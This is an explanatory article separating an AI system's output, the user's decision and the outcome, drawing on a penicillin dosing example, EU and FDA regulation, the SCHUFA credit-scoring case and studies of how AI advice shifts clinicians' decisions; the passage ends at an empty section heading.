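# AI output, user decision and outcome: telling them apart when people decide with AI

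## The penicillin example and the terms it defines

When a person makes a choice with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the system first produces an output, such as a recommended dose or a risk score. The person then makes a decision, which may or may not follow the output. The outcome is what happens afterward to the people the decision concerns. Hospitals, schools, lenders and child welfare offices all use AI systems to advise a person who makes the final decision.

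*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the terms with a prescription. An AI system recommends a 30 mg dose of penicillin. A doctor reads the recommendation and prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain lessens. The recommendation of 30 mg is the output, the doctor's choice of 50 mg is the decision, and the reduced pain is the outcome. The doctor, who works directly with the system, is the user. The patient and the patient's caregivers are stakeholders, meaning people whom the decision or the output affects.

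The output and the decision are easy to tell apart in this example because the two doses differ. If the doctor had prescribed 30 mg, there would still have been both an output and a decision, but a reader could easily mistake them for one thing because the number would be the same. A decision that differs from the output is called an override.

An "AI system" includes the algorithm, the interface, the explanations and everything else the user sees on the screen, even a "contact us" button. The "model" is the algorithm alone. The "AI creators" are all the people who helped to make the system, including designers, testers and outside consultants as well as programmers. Mansi and colleagues have no separate term for the organisation that puts a system to use, such as the hospital in the example. This organisation is usually called the deployer.

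### Where the terms come from

The three researchers, all at the Georgia Institute of Technology, work on explainable AI, which aims to give people understandable reasons for a system's output. They wanted to know whether such explanations help users act, a property they call actionability. An explanation can describe a model accurately and still leave a doctor not knowing what to do next.

The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five teachers to find out what users do with explanations. The doctors ranged from first-year residents to clinicians with more than 30 years of experience. The teachers all taught computer science in middle or high schools. The interviews were online, lasted 72 minutes on average and gave each participant an imagined situation. The doctors played an attending physician at a large hospital who uses an AI system to choose drug doses for a patient shared with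 other doctors, and they worked from a mock electronic health record. The teachers had to place students in computer science courses of different levels, also with a system's recommendations. The screens did not respond to clicks. Participants thought aloud and described what they would expect a button to do and what they would do next.

The researchers then coded the transcripts, labelling each relevant passage so that they could count and compare the passages. Participants used words about AI systems differently from the research literature, which made the labels ambiguous. So the first two authors listed the key terms, went back to the quotes that contained them and drafted definitions, which they revised until both agreed that the wording matched what participants had meant. Some terms are still the researchers' own, such as "stakeholders", which they used where participants often spoke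 of all the people a decision affects. The researchers don't attribute the penicillin example to any participant, and it appears to be their own illustration.

Mansi and colleagues show why such definitions are useful with the example of a system that helps welfare workers spot children at risk of violence. A worker who complains that "the AI system" does not fit the job may mean the screen, the explanation or the lack of any way to change a decision. A developer who uses "AI system" to mean the model will take this as a complaint about variables and accuracy, and may fix the wrong thing.

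The study's main product is a catalogue that links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Thirteen of the actions happen within the system, such as asking it for more information, and 17 happen outside it, such as ringing a pharmacist. The other 30 are what the researchers call mental state actions, which include comparing options, changing one's mind and coming to trust the system more. The researchers counted 2,190 instances of these in the interviews, compared with 200 instances of actions within the system and 270 of actions outside it. The figure offers some support for distinguishing output from decision, because so much of what participants described happens after a recommendation appears and before anyone acts on it.

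An earlier framework, presented by Mansi and Riedl (2023) in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, matched kinds of information to kinds of action. It drew on published surveys of explainable AI and did not define output or outcome. Those two terms were introduced later, with the interviews.

### How much weight the study can bear

Mansi and colleagues studied only fourteen people and call their findings formative. They note that the results depend on the scenario they wrote, how strongly each participant connected with it, and participants' differing experience. They expect other fields to differ from medicine and teaching. They also note that they looked mostly at written explanations, whereas a radiologist, for example, would need images.

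To check the coding, the second author independently recoded 160 of the 737 quotes. The two coders' agreement was 83.5 per cent on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. That is high by the usual conventions. It shows that the two researchers applied their labels consistently, but it cannot establish that all fourteen participants meant the same thing by "outcome". The participants were also shown only a picture of a system and described what they would do with it. None treated a patient or placed a student during the study, so the interviews contain intentions and expectations but no observed outcomes.

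Mansi and colleagues did not set out to discuss responsibility either, though their catalogue comes near the subject in places. One group of information categories is headed "User Accountability", but it covers ways of getting support and the consequences of using the system. One of the mental actions is to understand who holds which decision-making responsibilities, which is something a user might want to find out. Neither is a claim about who should answer for a bad result. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) come closer to the law. They argue that explanations should take account of the legal concerns of the people an AI system affects, so that those people can contest its use and its determinations. This too is a proposal about how to design explanations. The penicillin example only supplies terms for stating arguments about blame and liability, and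 the arguments themselves have to come from ethics, law and other research.

The paper does not always use these terms as it defines them. It lists "setting expectations about the model outcome" among users' mental actions, and describes participants working out how "AI outcomes" could enter their decision-making. In its list of actions within the system, a user who presses a button to agree with the AI accepts a "system-provided outcome". By the paper's own definitions, the user is accepting an output, since no patient has taken anything yet. The paper also defines "outcome" in two slightly different ways, and sometimes uses "decision" to mean what the model recommends.

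This ambiguity does little harm in a catalogue of actions, because the context usually makes the meaning clear. It could do more harm in the notes on a disputed prescription, where "the doctor accepted the outcome" might mean that the doctor agreed to a recommended dose or that the doctor was satisfied with how the patient did.

### Checking the dose

The example's doses of 30 mg and 50 mg are low compared with those in clinical guidelines. For strep throat, a group A streptococcus infection, the American public health agency CDC recommends penicillin V, an oral form of the drug, for ten days. Adolescents and adults take 250 mg four times a day or 500 mg twice a day; children take 250 mg two or three times a day. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, sets a higher adult dose for a sore throat, at 500 mg four times a day or 1,000 mg twice a day, for five to ten days. The smallest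 dose of the drug that NICE lists is 62.5 mg four times a day, for infants under one year. The 50 mg that the doctor in the example prescribes is less than a single infant dose, and the 30 mg that the system recommends is less than half of one.

Mansi and colleagues do not say how often the patient takes the drug, but even four 50 mg doses a day would total only 200 mg, a fifth of the 1,000 mg that an adult takes daily under the CDC regimen. The CDC's guidance does include a dose of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for amoxicillin, a related drug. Adding "per kilogram" would bring the example closer to practice, but nothing in the paper suggests that Mansi and colleagues meant this.

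ContagionLive (2026) dates the CDC's guidance page to 18 November 2025. The Infectious Diseases Society of America also revised its strep throat guideline in 2025, but the revision covers whom to test and does not change its treatment advice, according to UConn School of Pharmacy's *Optimizing Care in Streptococcal Pharyngitis*. All these recommendations are for sore throats, and doctors use other doses for other infections.

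The outcome is also odd, because penicillin acts on bacteria and does not relieve pain directly. It can end the pain sooner by treating the infection behind it, but NICE puts the gain for sore throats at only about 16 hours on average and notes that most people feel better within a week with or without an antibiotic. For the pain itself, NICE suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen. The interviews may explain the mismatch. One doctor in the study talked about gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, and another about a pain specialist, so the mock case may well have involved pain treatment, with penicillin substituted later as a more familiar name.

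The definitions still hold because the numbers serve as labels, and any two different doses would distinguish an output from a decision equally well. Judging whether the system or the doctor was right would require a case with real doses, because both doses in this example are wrong under the guidelines for sore throat.

Suppose an adult in the United States has a sore throat, and a rapid test confirms strep. The AI system recommends 250 mg of penicillin V twice a day for ten days, a CDC regimen for children. The doctor notices this and prescribes 500 mg twice a day for ten days, a CDC regimen for adults. Three days later, the patient's throat has stopped hurting. The treatment also matters to the patient's household, because antibiotics make the patient less likely to pass the infection on.

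| Term | Original example | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 30 mg of penicillin recommended | 250 mg of penicillin V twice a day recommended |
| User | Doctor | Doctor |
| Decision | 50 mg prescribed | 500 mg twice a day prescribed |
| Stakeholders | Patient and caregivers | Patient and household |
| Outcome | Less pain | No pain after three days |

With real doses, the output, the decision and the outcome can each be judged separately. The output departs from the CDC's guidance for adults, the decision to prescribe 500 mg twice a day follows that guidance, and the outcome is good. These judgments depend on the standard used. NICE's guideline lists 500 mg twice a day as a regimen for children aged 6 to 11, so a doctor in England might consider the same prescription too low for an adult.

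### The letters A, D and Y

Single letters help keep the parts separate. A stands for the output (the advice), D for the decision and Y for the outcome, its usual letter in statistics. In the realistic version, A is 250 mg twice a day, D is 500 mg twice a day and Y is a throat that no longer hurts after three days. An override is any case where D differs from A.

In the simplest arrangement the letters form a chain:

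A → D → Y

The output may influence the decision, the decision influences the outcome, and the output affects the outcome in no other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a method that relies on such a chain to evaluate AI advice. Researchers randomly choose the cases in which the human decision-maker receives the AI recommendation, and they use a single-blind design to guarantee that providing it can change the outcome only through the human's decision. Outside an experiment, the output can affect the outcome in other ways. If the patient sees "250 mg" on the doctor's screen, worries about the higher dose and takes half the tablets, the output (A) has affected the outcome (Y) without going through the doctor's decision (D).

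The letters also help to separate an outcome from an effect. An effect is the difference between the outcome that occurred and the one that would have occurred under another decision or output. Write Y(500) for the number of days the throat hurts if the doctor prescribes 500 mg twice a day, and Y(250) for the number if the doctor follows the system. The effect of the override on the length of the pain is then

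Y(500) − Y(250)

We observe only Y(500), which is three days. The patient might have recovered just as fast on the lower dose, and then the effect on the pain would be zero even though the outcome is good.

### Three senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean three things. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, as the doctor, the AI creators and the pharmacist who handed over the tablets may all have done. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for something, which usually depends on what a person knew and could have done. Legal liability means being required by law to answer for a harm, usually by paying compensation.

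A person can bear one of these without the others. If the patient has a penicillin allergy that no one could have known about, the doctor's prescription helped cause the reaction, but it would be hard to blame the doctor. Whether anyone owes the patient money depends on local law.

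## The output, or what the AI system produces

The output is only what the AI system generates for a particular case. Mansi and colleagues distinguish it from "information", which is content on the same screen that the AI did not generate, such as contact details. An explanation that the system writes for one patient is therefore part of the output, but a fixed link to the hospital's dosing guideline is not.

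An AI system can produce an output that the user never sees. Some hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Module, a program inside the electronic health record that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The module calculates a risk score from the patient's record and any test results, and alerts doctors and nurses if the score is above a threshold (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, 2024). They can agree with the alert, disagree or dismiss it. If the score is below the threshold, staff get no alert, even though the module has produced a score. A missing alert can mislead them as badly as a false one. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on programs that advise clinicians, that people who over-rely on an automated system may fail to act because nothing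 prompted them.

The output sometimes comes after the user's first choice. One of the FDA's examples is software that flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. The doctor has already chosen the drug when the flag appears and then has to choose again, so the sequence from output to decision starts partway through the doctor's work.

### Five kinds of output

Outputs differ in how much they leave to the user. In the example of the adult with a sore throat, suppose the hospital can choose among five versions of the system.

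| Kind of output | In the penicillin case | What the doctor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A 70 per cent chance that the infection is strep | Decide whether to test or treat, and choose the drug and dose |
| Ranked list | Three penicillin V regimens, with 250 mg twice a day at the top | Pick one, or something that is not on the list |
| Single recommendation | 250 mg twice a day | Accept or reject it, then write the order |
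| Pre-filled order | A form that already reads 250 mg twice a day | Sign it, or change it first |
| Order sent without review | 250 mg twice a day goes straight to the pharmacy | Nothing |

The risk score leaves the doctor the most to decide. It also makes an override harder to define, because a prescription cannot match or depart from "70 per cent". A doctor can override a score only once someone has set a rule for acting on it, such as giving an antibiotic to every patient above 50 per cent. The choice is still the doctor's if she applies such a rule from her own judgment, but part of it moves into the output if the hospital builds the rule into the system as a threshold.

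A ranked list leaves less for the doctor to decide, because someone has already chosen which regimens to include. She can prescribe a regimen that the list omits, but she has to think of it herself.

The single recommendation and the pre-filled order contain the same dose, 250 mg, but differ in what the doctor has to do to prescribe a different one. After reading a recommendation, she must write the order herself, so typing 500 is no harder than typing 250. The pre-filled order stays at 250 unless she changes it. The doctor still decides in both cases, because she can prescribe 500 mg either way, and signing the unchanged form is a decision to prescribe 250 mg. The signed form doesn't show how much thought she gave that decision.

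At the fifth step, the doctor no longer makes a decision, so in the letters used earlier, A → D → Y becomes A → Y. Someone at the hospital decided to let the system send orders, but that person was deciding for all future patients and never saw this patient's dose. If a pharmacist checks each order and can refuse it, the pharmacist is the user and decides about this patient.

Some designs fall between the last two steps. Suppose the system messages the doctor and sends the order after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it. The log would look the same whether the doctor read the message and decided to let the order go, or was in the operating theatre, never saw the message and so made no decision.

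How much an output leaves the user to decide also depends on what it is about. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians who had used the Epic module and considered it useless or even an intimidating competitor. The researchers divide diagnosis into four stages: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The module addresses only the last. They built a prototype, SepsisLab, that displays how uncertain its prediction is and suggests which missing laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty. A suggested test is a specific recommendation, but it leaves the diagnosis to the clinician. The clinicians preferred this design. Because the study involved only six clinicians and a prototype, it is evidence of what clinicians want from an output but does not establish that they would diagnose sepsis better with SepsisLab.

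### Faulty outputs

An output can be wrong in several ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The system may predict wrongly, but a single patient rarely proves this, because someone with a 70 per cent chance of strep may not have it. Detecting the error usually takes many patients. If the system gives 100 people a 70 per cent chance of strep, about 70 of them should have it. If only 30 do, the prediction is faulty, and the AI's creators would have to correct the model.

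The system may also predict correctly but give the wrong advice. In the realistic version of the example, the system correctly predicts that an adult patient has strep but recommends a children's regimen. Retraining the model to recognise strep would not help, because the error is in the step from diagnosis to dose.

In other cases the advice is right for the data entered but wrong for the patient. Suppose a clerk typed the patient's age as 9 when it was 39, and the software recommended the children's regimen. A programmer would find no bug, but a doctor who followed the recommendation would give an adult a child's dose. Anyone who calls an output correct should therefore say whether they mean correct for the record or for the patient. The record is what needs fixing here, though software design can help catch the error. The FDA recommends that software alert clinicians to missing, corrupted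 or unexpected input values, and an age of 9 next to a weight of 80 kg would be a good reason for an alert.

All of these faults exist before the doctor does anything. If x is the facts about the patient and S(x) is the set of doses that the chosen standard allows for such a patient, a recommended dose A is faulty when it lies outside S(x). This definition doesn't depend on the decision, D, or the outcome, Y. For an adult with strep, S(x) contains the CDC's two adult regimens but not 30 mg at any frequency a doctor would plausibly choose. If the doctor notices, prescribes 500 mg twice a day and the patient recovers, the 30 mg recommendation is just as faulty as if she had followed it.

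Faulty advice that a doctor rejects may not harm that patient, but the same rule could recommend 30 mg to the next patient, whose doctor might be too busy to catch the error. A hospital that investigated only injuries would not find the fault until a patient was hurt. It would do better to review overrides as well, although an override doesn't prove that the output was wrong. In the original example, the doctor's override is also too low.

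### "Decisions" as outputs in European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats a decision as one kind of AI output. The Act defines an AI system partly by the outputs it generates, and SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* quotes the list: "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". In the penicillin example, by contrast, "decision" means the user's choice, so no AI system can produce one.

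Most terms in one vocabulary translate easily into the other. In the Act's terms, the risk score is a prediction, and the ranked list and the single dose are recommendations. An order the system sends to the pharmacy without review is the clearest case of a decision in the Act's sense, since it takes effect without a user choosing it. The pre-filled order is harder to classify, because it is a recommendation that becomes an order with one signature.

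The Act's definition determines which software the law covers. This doesn't require knowing who made the final choice, and a narrower list of outputs would leave odd gaps, since a law that covers systems that suggest doses should also cover systems that order them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to help organisations work out whether their software meets the definition, but they are not binding.

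"Automated decision-making" is an older phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a website that automatically turns down a credit application. The phrase is meant to protect the applicant, for whom a refusal has the same consequences whether or not an employee approved it. The terms in the penicillin example are meant to identify where a person made a choice, which someone needs to know when designing a screen for doctors or asking what a particular doctor did.

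People get confused when they switch between vocabularies without saying so. Suppose a contract makes the supplier responsible for "decisions of the AI system". A lawyer thinking of the AI Act might exclude the recommended 250 mg, because the Act lists recommendations separately from decisions. A hospital manager might assume the clause covers everything on the screen.

### The SCHUFA case

The distinction is harder to draw in credit scoring than in prescribing. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their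 weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

This defence relied on the distinction between output and decision. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21) that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract.

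The court considered three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble the term may include a "measure", and the court found it broad enough to cover calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated. On the third condition, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

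The court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank alone made a decision, the special rules on automated decisions would not apply to SCHUFA. OQ could not use those rules to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because a lender generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

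Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, called it "less clear" that a SCHUFA score can be a decision, and noted how much the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' behaviour. Because of that reliance, SCHUFA's legal duties depend partly on what its customers do with its scores. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses almost everyone with a low score, while the other treats the score as one factor among many and often lends anyway. Under the ruling, the score is a decision in relation to the first bank but may not be one in relation to the second, although SCHUFA did the same thing both times.

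The banks in this case left themselves almost nothing to decide when a credit score was low, even though a credit score is a risk score, the kind of output, of the five, that in principle leaves the user the most to decide. The form of an output sets how much a user could decide, but habit or company policy may greatly reduce that.

The CJEU left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Article 22 permits automated decisions where a contract requires them, where national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court had named Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act as the only possible authorisation, but seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that court to decide whether it was.

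### Whether a clinician can check the advice

US regulators consider whether the person who reads the output can check the basis for it. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which makes a minor correction to the 6 January version and is not legally binding.

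Under the third criterion, the FDA sorts outputs in roughly the same order as the five kinds above. Lists of treatment options, including prioritized lists, count as recommendations, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. Until 2026, exempt software could only offer a list, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

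One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. A system that named penicillin V for a sore throat would closely resemble this example. A system that recommended only 500 mg twice a day would be harder to defend, because the CDC lists two regimens for adults, so more than one option is appropriate. An order that took effect without a professional's review would presumably fail both the third and fourth criteria.

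The FDA considers how urgent the decision is as well as the kind of output. It extends its tolerance to software that produces a score for a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not if the score covers the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm therefore remains a device. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

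The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has time to consider the options and is free to reject them. The program still counts as a medical device because she cannot tell which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the training cases resemble her patients or which variables most influenced the list. She therefore has little basis for judging whether to follow the advice.

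### What each test misses

The FDA's question, applied to OQ's score, is whether a loan officer could independently review the basis for it. The CJEU's reasoning suggests not, since lenders generally lack the information. The two tests would therefore raise the same concern on these facts, but the CJEU considered what lenders did with the score, while the FDA considers what the software is intended to let a clinician do. A regulator can examine that intended use before anyone has used the software.

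Each approach has a weakness that the other partly covers. Software that gives doctors everything they need to check a recommendation would meet the FDA's fourth criterion even if the doctors never looked. The CJEU's approach would catch this habitual reliance, but a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove such reliance. If a score is accurate, a lender who examined every application from scratch would also refuse most people with low scores. To distinguish this lender from one who never opens the file, one would need to know what each does when the score is wrong.

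Both rules depend on the distinction between output and decision. A bank can draw strongly on a score only if the score and the bank's refusal are separate things. The CJEU even allowed that the refusal might have been a second automated decision. The FDA's fourth criterion likewise distinguishes a recommendation from a clinician's own judgment. The CJEU rejected only the conclusion SCHUFA drew from the distinction, that a company has none of the duties attached to decisions as long as its customers make the final choice.

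It is unclear how far this reasoning would apply to a hospital. A prescription can affect a patient as significantly as a refused loan, and doctors who signed almost every pre-filled order would be drawing strongly on the output. But the CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection when three parties are involved, with one holding the information and another dealing with the customer. A hospital that runs its own dosing system may be able to explain the recommendation itself, which weakens that argument, but one that buys the system from a supplier with trade secrets is more like OQ's bank.

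## The decision, or what the user chooses

A doctor who signs a pre-filled order without reading it has made a decision, D, but how far that choice was her own depends on four conditions. She needs the authority to set the dose, and there must be other doses she could prescribe without facing unreasonable consequences. She also needs the relevant information, such as the patient's weight, allergies and test results, and enough time to weigh it. All four are matters of degree, and they concern the doctor's opportunity to choose, whether or not she uses it.

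Four hypothetical doctors each see a recommendation of 30 mg. One reads the patient's record and prescribes 50 mg. Another reads the record just as carefully and agrees with 30 mg. A third clicks "accept" after two seconds, as she has done with every order that morning. The fourth thinks 50 mg would be better but prescribes 30 mg because her hospital cuts the bonuses of doctors who often override the system.

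| Condition | Overrides with 50 mg | Accepts 30 mg after checking | Clicks through | Hospital penalises overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper |
| Real alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the penalty |
| Relevant information | Yes | Yes | Available but unread | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Depends on her workload | Yes |

An override proves only that a doctor could depart from the output, not that she decided for herself. A doctor who gives every patient 50 mg out of habit would override a recommendation of 30 mg without opening the record. A doctor who checks the record and agrees with 30 mg has made the decision her own as fully as one who checks it and prescribes 50 mg. As with the two kinds of lender, only a bad recommendation would distinguish her from a doctor who approves the output without checking and would have signed for 300 mg just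 as quickly.

The doctor who clicks through is a harder case because the answer depends on how much time she has. If she has forty orders waiting and a few seconds for each, she can't weigh them, and the hospital has left her little to do but sign. If she has ten free minutes and clicks anyway, she meets all four conditions, so the decision is hers, though a careless one. How much blame she deserves is a separate question.

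Penalties affect which doses the doctor can realistically choose. Giving a one-line reason takes twenty seconds and leaves 50 mg as a real option. A smaller bonus makes 50 mg harder to choose, and the threat of dismissal may rule it out, much as banks left themselves almost no choice when a SCHUFA score was low. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* also reports cost pressures as a possible risk to doctors' autonomy, based on preliminary interviews, although most participants did not fear losing it. A penalty also makes the hospital's data misleading, because anyone who counts matches will take the doctor's 30 mg as agreement.

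### D(0) and D(1)

A doctor can meet all four conditions and still choose differently because of the output. D(0) is the decision she would make without seeing the output, and D(1) is the decision she makes when she sees it.

Suppose a doctor would have prescribed 80 mg on her own. She sees the system's 30 mg, begins to think that 80 mg is too high and settles on 50 mg. Then D(0) is 80, A is 30 and D(1) is 50. Her decision differs from the output by 20 mg, so it is an override. But the effect of the output on her decision is

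D(1) − D(0) = 50 − 80 = −30 mg

She rejected the output, but it still led her to lower the dose by 30 mg. That is 0.6 of the 50 mg difference between her own choice and the advised dose.

Other combinations are possible when the system recommends 30 mg:

| D(0) | D(1) | Override? | Change in dose | Share of the distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mg | 50 mg | Yes | −30 mg | 0.6 |
| 50 mg | 50 mg | Yes | 0 | 0 |
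| 80 mg | 30 mg | No | −50 mg | 1 |
| 30 mg | 30 mg | No | 0 | Undefined |
| 50 mg | 60 mg | Yes | +10 mg | −0.5 |

If an AI recommends 30 mg to a doctor who would have prescribed that dose anyway, her prescription matches the output, but the output hasn't changed it. The output may have made her more confident, but we can't tell that from the dose. A doctor who raises her planned dose from 50 mg to 60 mg after seeing the output has moved away from the advice, perhaps because it made her think of a reason for a higher dose.

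An influenced decision can still be the doctor's own. A colleague's remark might also have lowered the dose by 30 mg, and nobody would say that the colleague had made the decision. The reason for the change matters, and the 30 mg difference doesn't show it. The output helped the doctor reason if the low recommendation led her to recheck the record and notice poor kidney function, but not if she merely moved toward the number on the screen without thinking it through.

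Nobody can observe both D(0) and D(1) for the same doctor, patient and moment, so researchers must estimate one of them. They can look at what other doctors prescribe for the same patient without the output, but doctors differ. They can ask a doctor for a dose before showing her the output, but she may stick to that dose because she has stated it, or change it on reflection regardless of the output. Or they can show the output in randomly chosen cases and compare the average doses with and without it, but they can't tell from those averages what any one doctor would have done.

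### What advice does to doctors' doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that compared the doses different intensive care doctors chose for the same patients. Each of the 86 doctors saw 16 computer-based cases from a pool of 24 patients with sepsis, and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. For each case, they saw either no advice, the doses that fellow doctors had prescribed, a dose from a system called the AI Clinician, or the system's dose with a simple explanation listing the patient data that had most influenced it.

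With the AI's suggestion, fluid doses differed from the no-advice doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and with the added explanation by 85 ml. Both shifts were statistically significant, but the 70 ml shift with colleagues' doses was not. Vasopressor doses showed the same pattern. These averages count rises and falls alike, so they show that doses changed but not how often they moved toward the advice. Doctors' doses also became more alike when the recommendation was lower than the usual dose and more varied when it was higher, perhaps because only some doctors were willing to go higher.

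The doctors didn't find the explanations very useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated them 2.22 on average and senior doctors 1.97. But a doctor's rating did not correlate with how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. This is a reason to be cautious about users' reports of their own independence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said of using AI answers, "So I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." The trainee does make the decision, but D(1) and D(0) differ in whether the trainee has seen the answer, and the trainee has no direct way to know what D(0) would have been.

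Nagendran and colleagues couldn't judge whether the changed doses were better, because doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor a sepsis patient should get. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by asking five experienced specialists, who saw none of the AI's advice, to rate every available treatment in advance. Treatments with the panel's highest rating for a patient counted as optimal.

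The experiment involved 228 critical care physicians in the United States and six written cases based on real, complicated patients. Each physician worked through four to six cases, with 14 to 16 treatments to choose from in each, and took a median of 106 seconds per decision. They had AI advice in all but one randomly chosen case. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid.

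| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over physicians without advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped.

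To find out how physicians did better than their advice, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They classed each choice as matching the advice, adjacent to it or apart from it. An adjacent choice matched the advice on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. For example, a physician might accept the recommended fluid but give one vasopressor where the system recommended none.

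Physicians who saw the system's recommendation chose that treatment 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for physicians without advice. The increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations, which suggests that some physicians relied on advice they should have rejected. Adjacent choices, however, fell from 48.7 to 21.3 per cent when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5 to 38.8 per cent when it was poor, although this rise could be due to chance. After poor advice, adjacent choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

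These physicians resemble the doctor who goes from 80 mg to 50 mg. A hospital that logged only "followed" and "not followed" would count every adjacent choice as a rejection and miss the AI's influence. It is less certain that the physicians were skilfully correcting the system. There were only six cases, so the evidence for this depends heavily on where the best treatments happened to lie on the grid. The physicians were also treating written cases, so nobody could observe survival, and the panel's ratings stand in for it.

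### How the advice enters the reasoning

Doses show that advice changes decisions, but they show little about how. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning itself. They first followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis cases. Each doctor had AI information in three cases and none in the fourth. The information varied, and included risk scores, unusual features of the patient, what other clinicians had done, and direct recommendations.

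The researchers found eleven patterns of influence. In acceptance, a doctor without a plan adopts the AI's plan, and in confirmation, a doctor who already has a plan becomes more confident because the AI agrees. Doctors who adapted the AI's plan often changed its timing. For example, one doctor who was advised to add a second vasopressor decided to give fluids first and add the drug only if the fluids failed.

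The AI display seems to have led some doctors to consider a treatment they would not have thought of, merely by mentioning it. In one case, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them.

Rejected advice can also affect a doctor's reasoning. One doctor disagreed with a display that favoured giving a patient no vasopressors. While explaining why the patient needed them, the doctor thought of a possible diagnosis, a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease, which strengthened the case for the drugs. The researchers call this justified rejection. The doctor's reasons had changed, but D(0) and D(1) might still be equal, because the doctor might have given the same treatment without the AI.

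Advice could also push a decision in the opposite direction from the one it suggested. For another patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time on her heart, concluded that the valve problem had resolved, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

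The groups in these comparisons are tiny, and doctors who have to explain themselves aloud may reason more carefully than they would on a ward. Their explanations may also be incomplete, since doctors' ratings corresponded poorly to their doses in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues. Still, the think-aloud sessions show ways in which an output can influence a doctor's decision even when she rejects it.

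### Human alone, human with AI and AI alone

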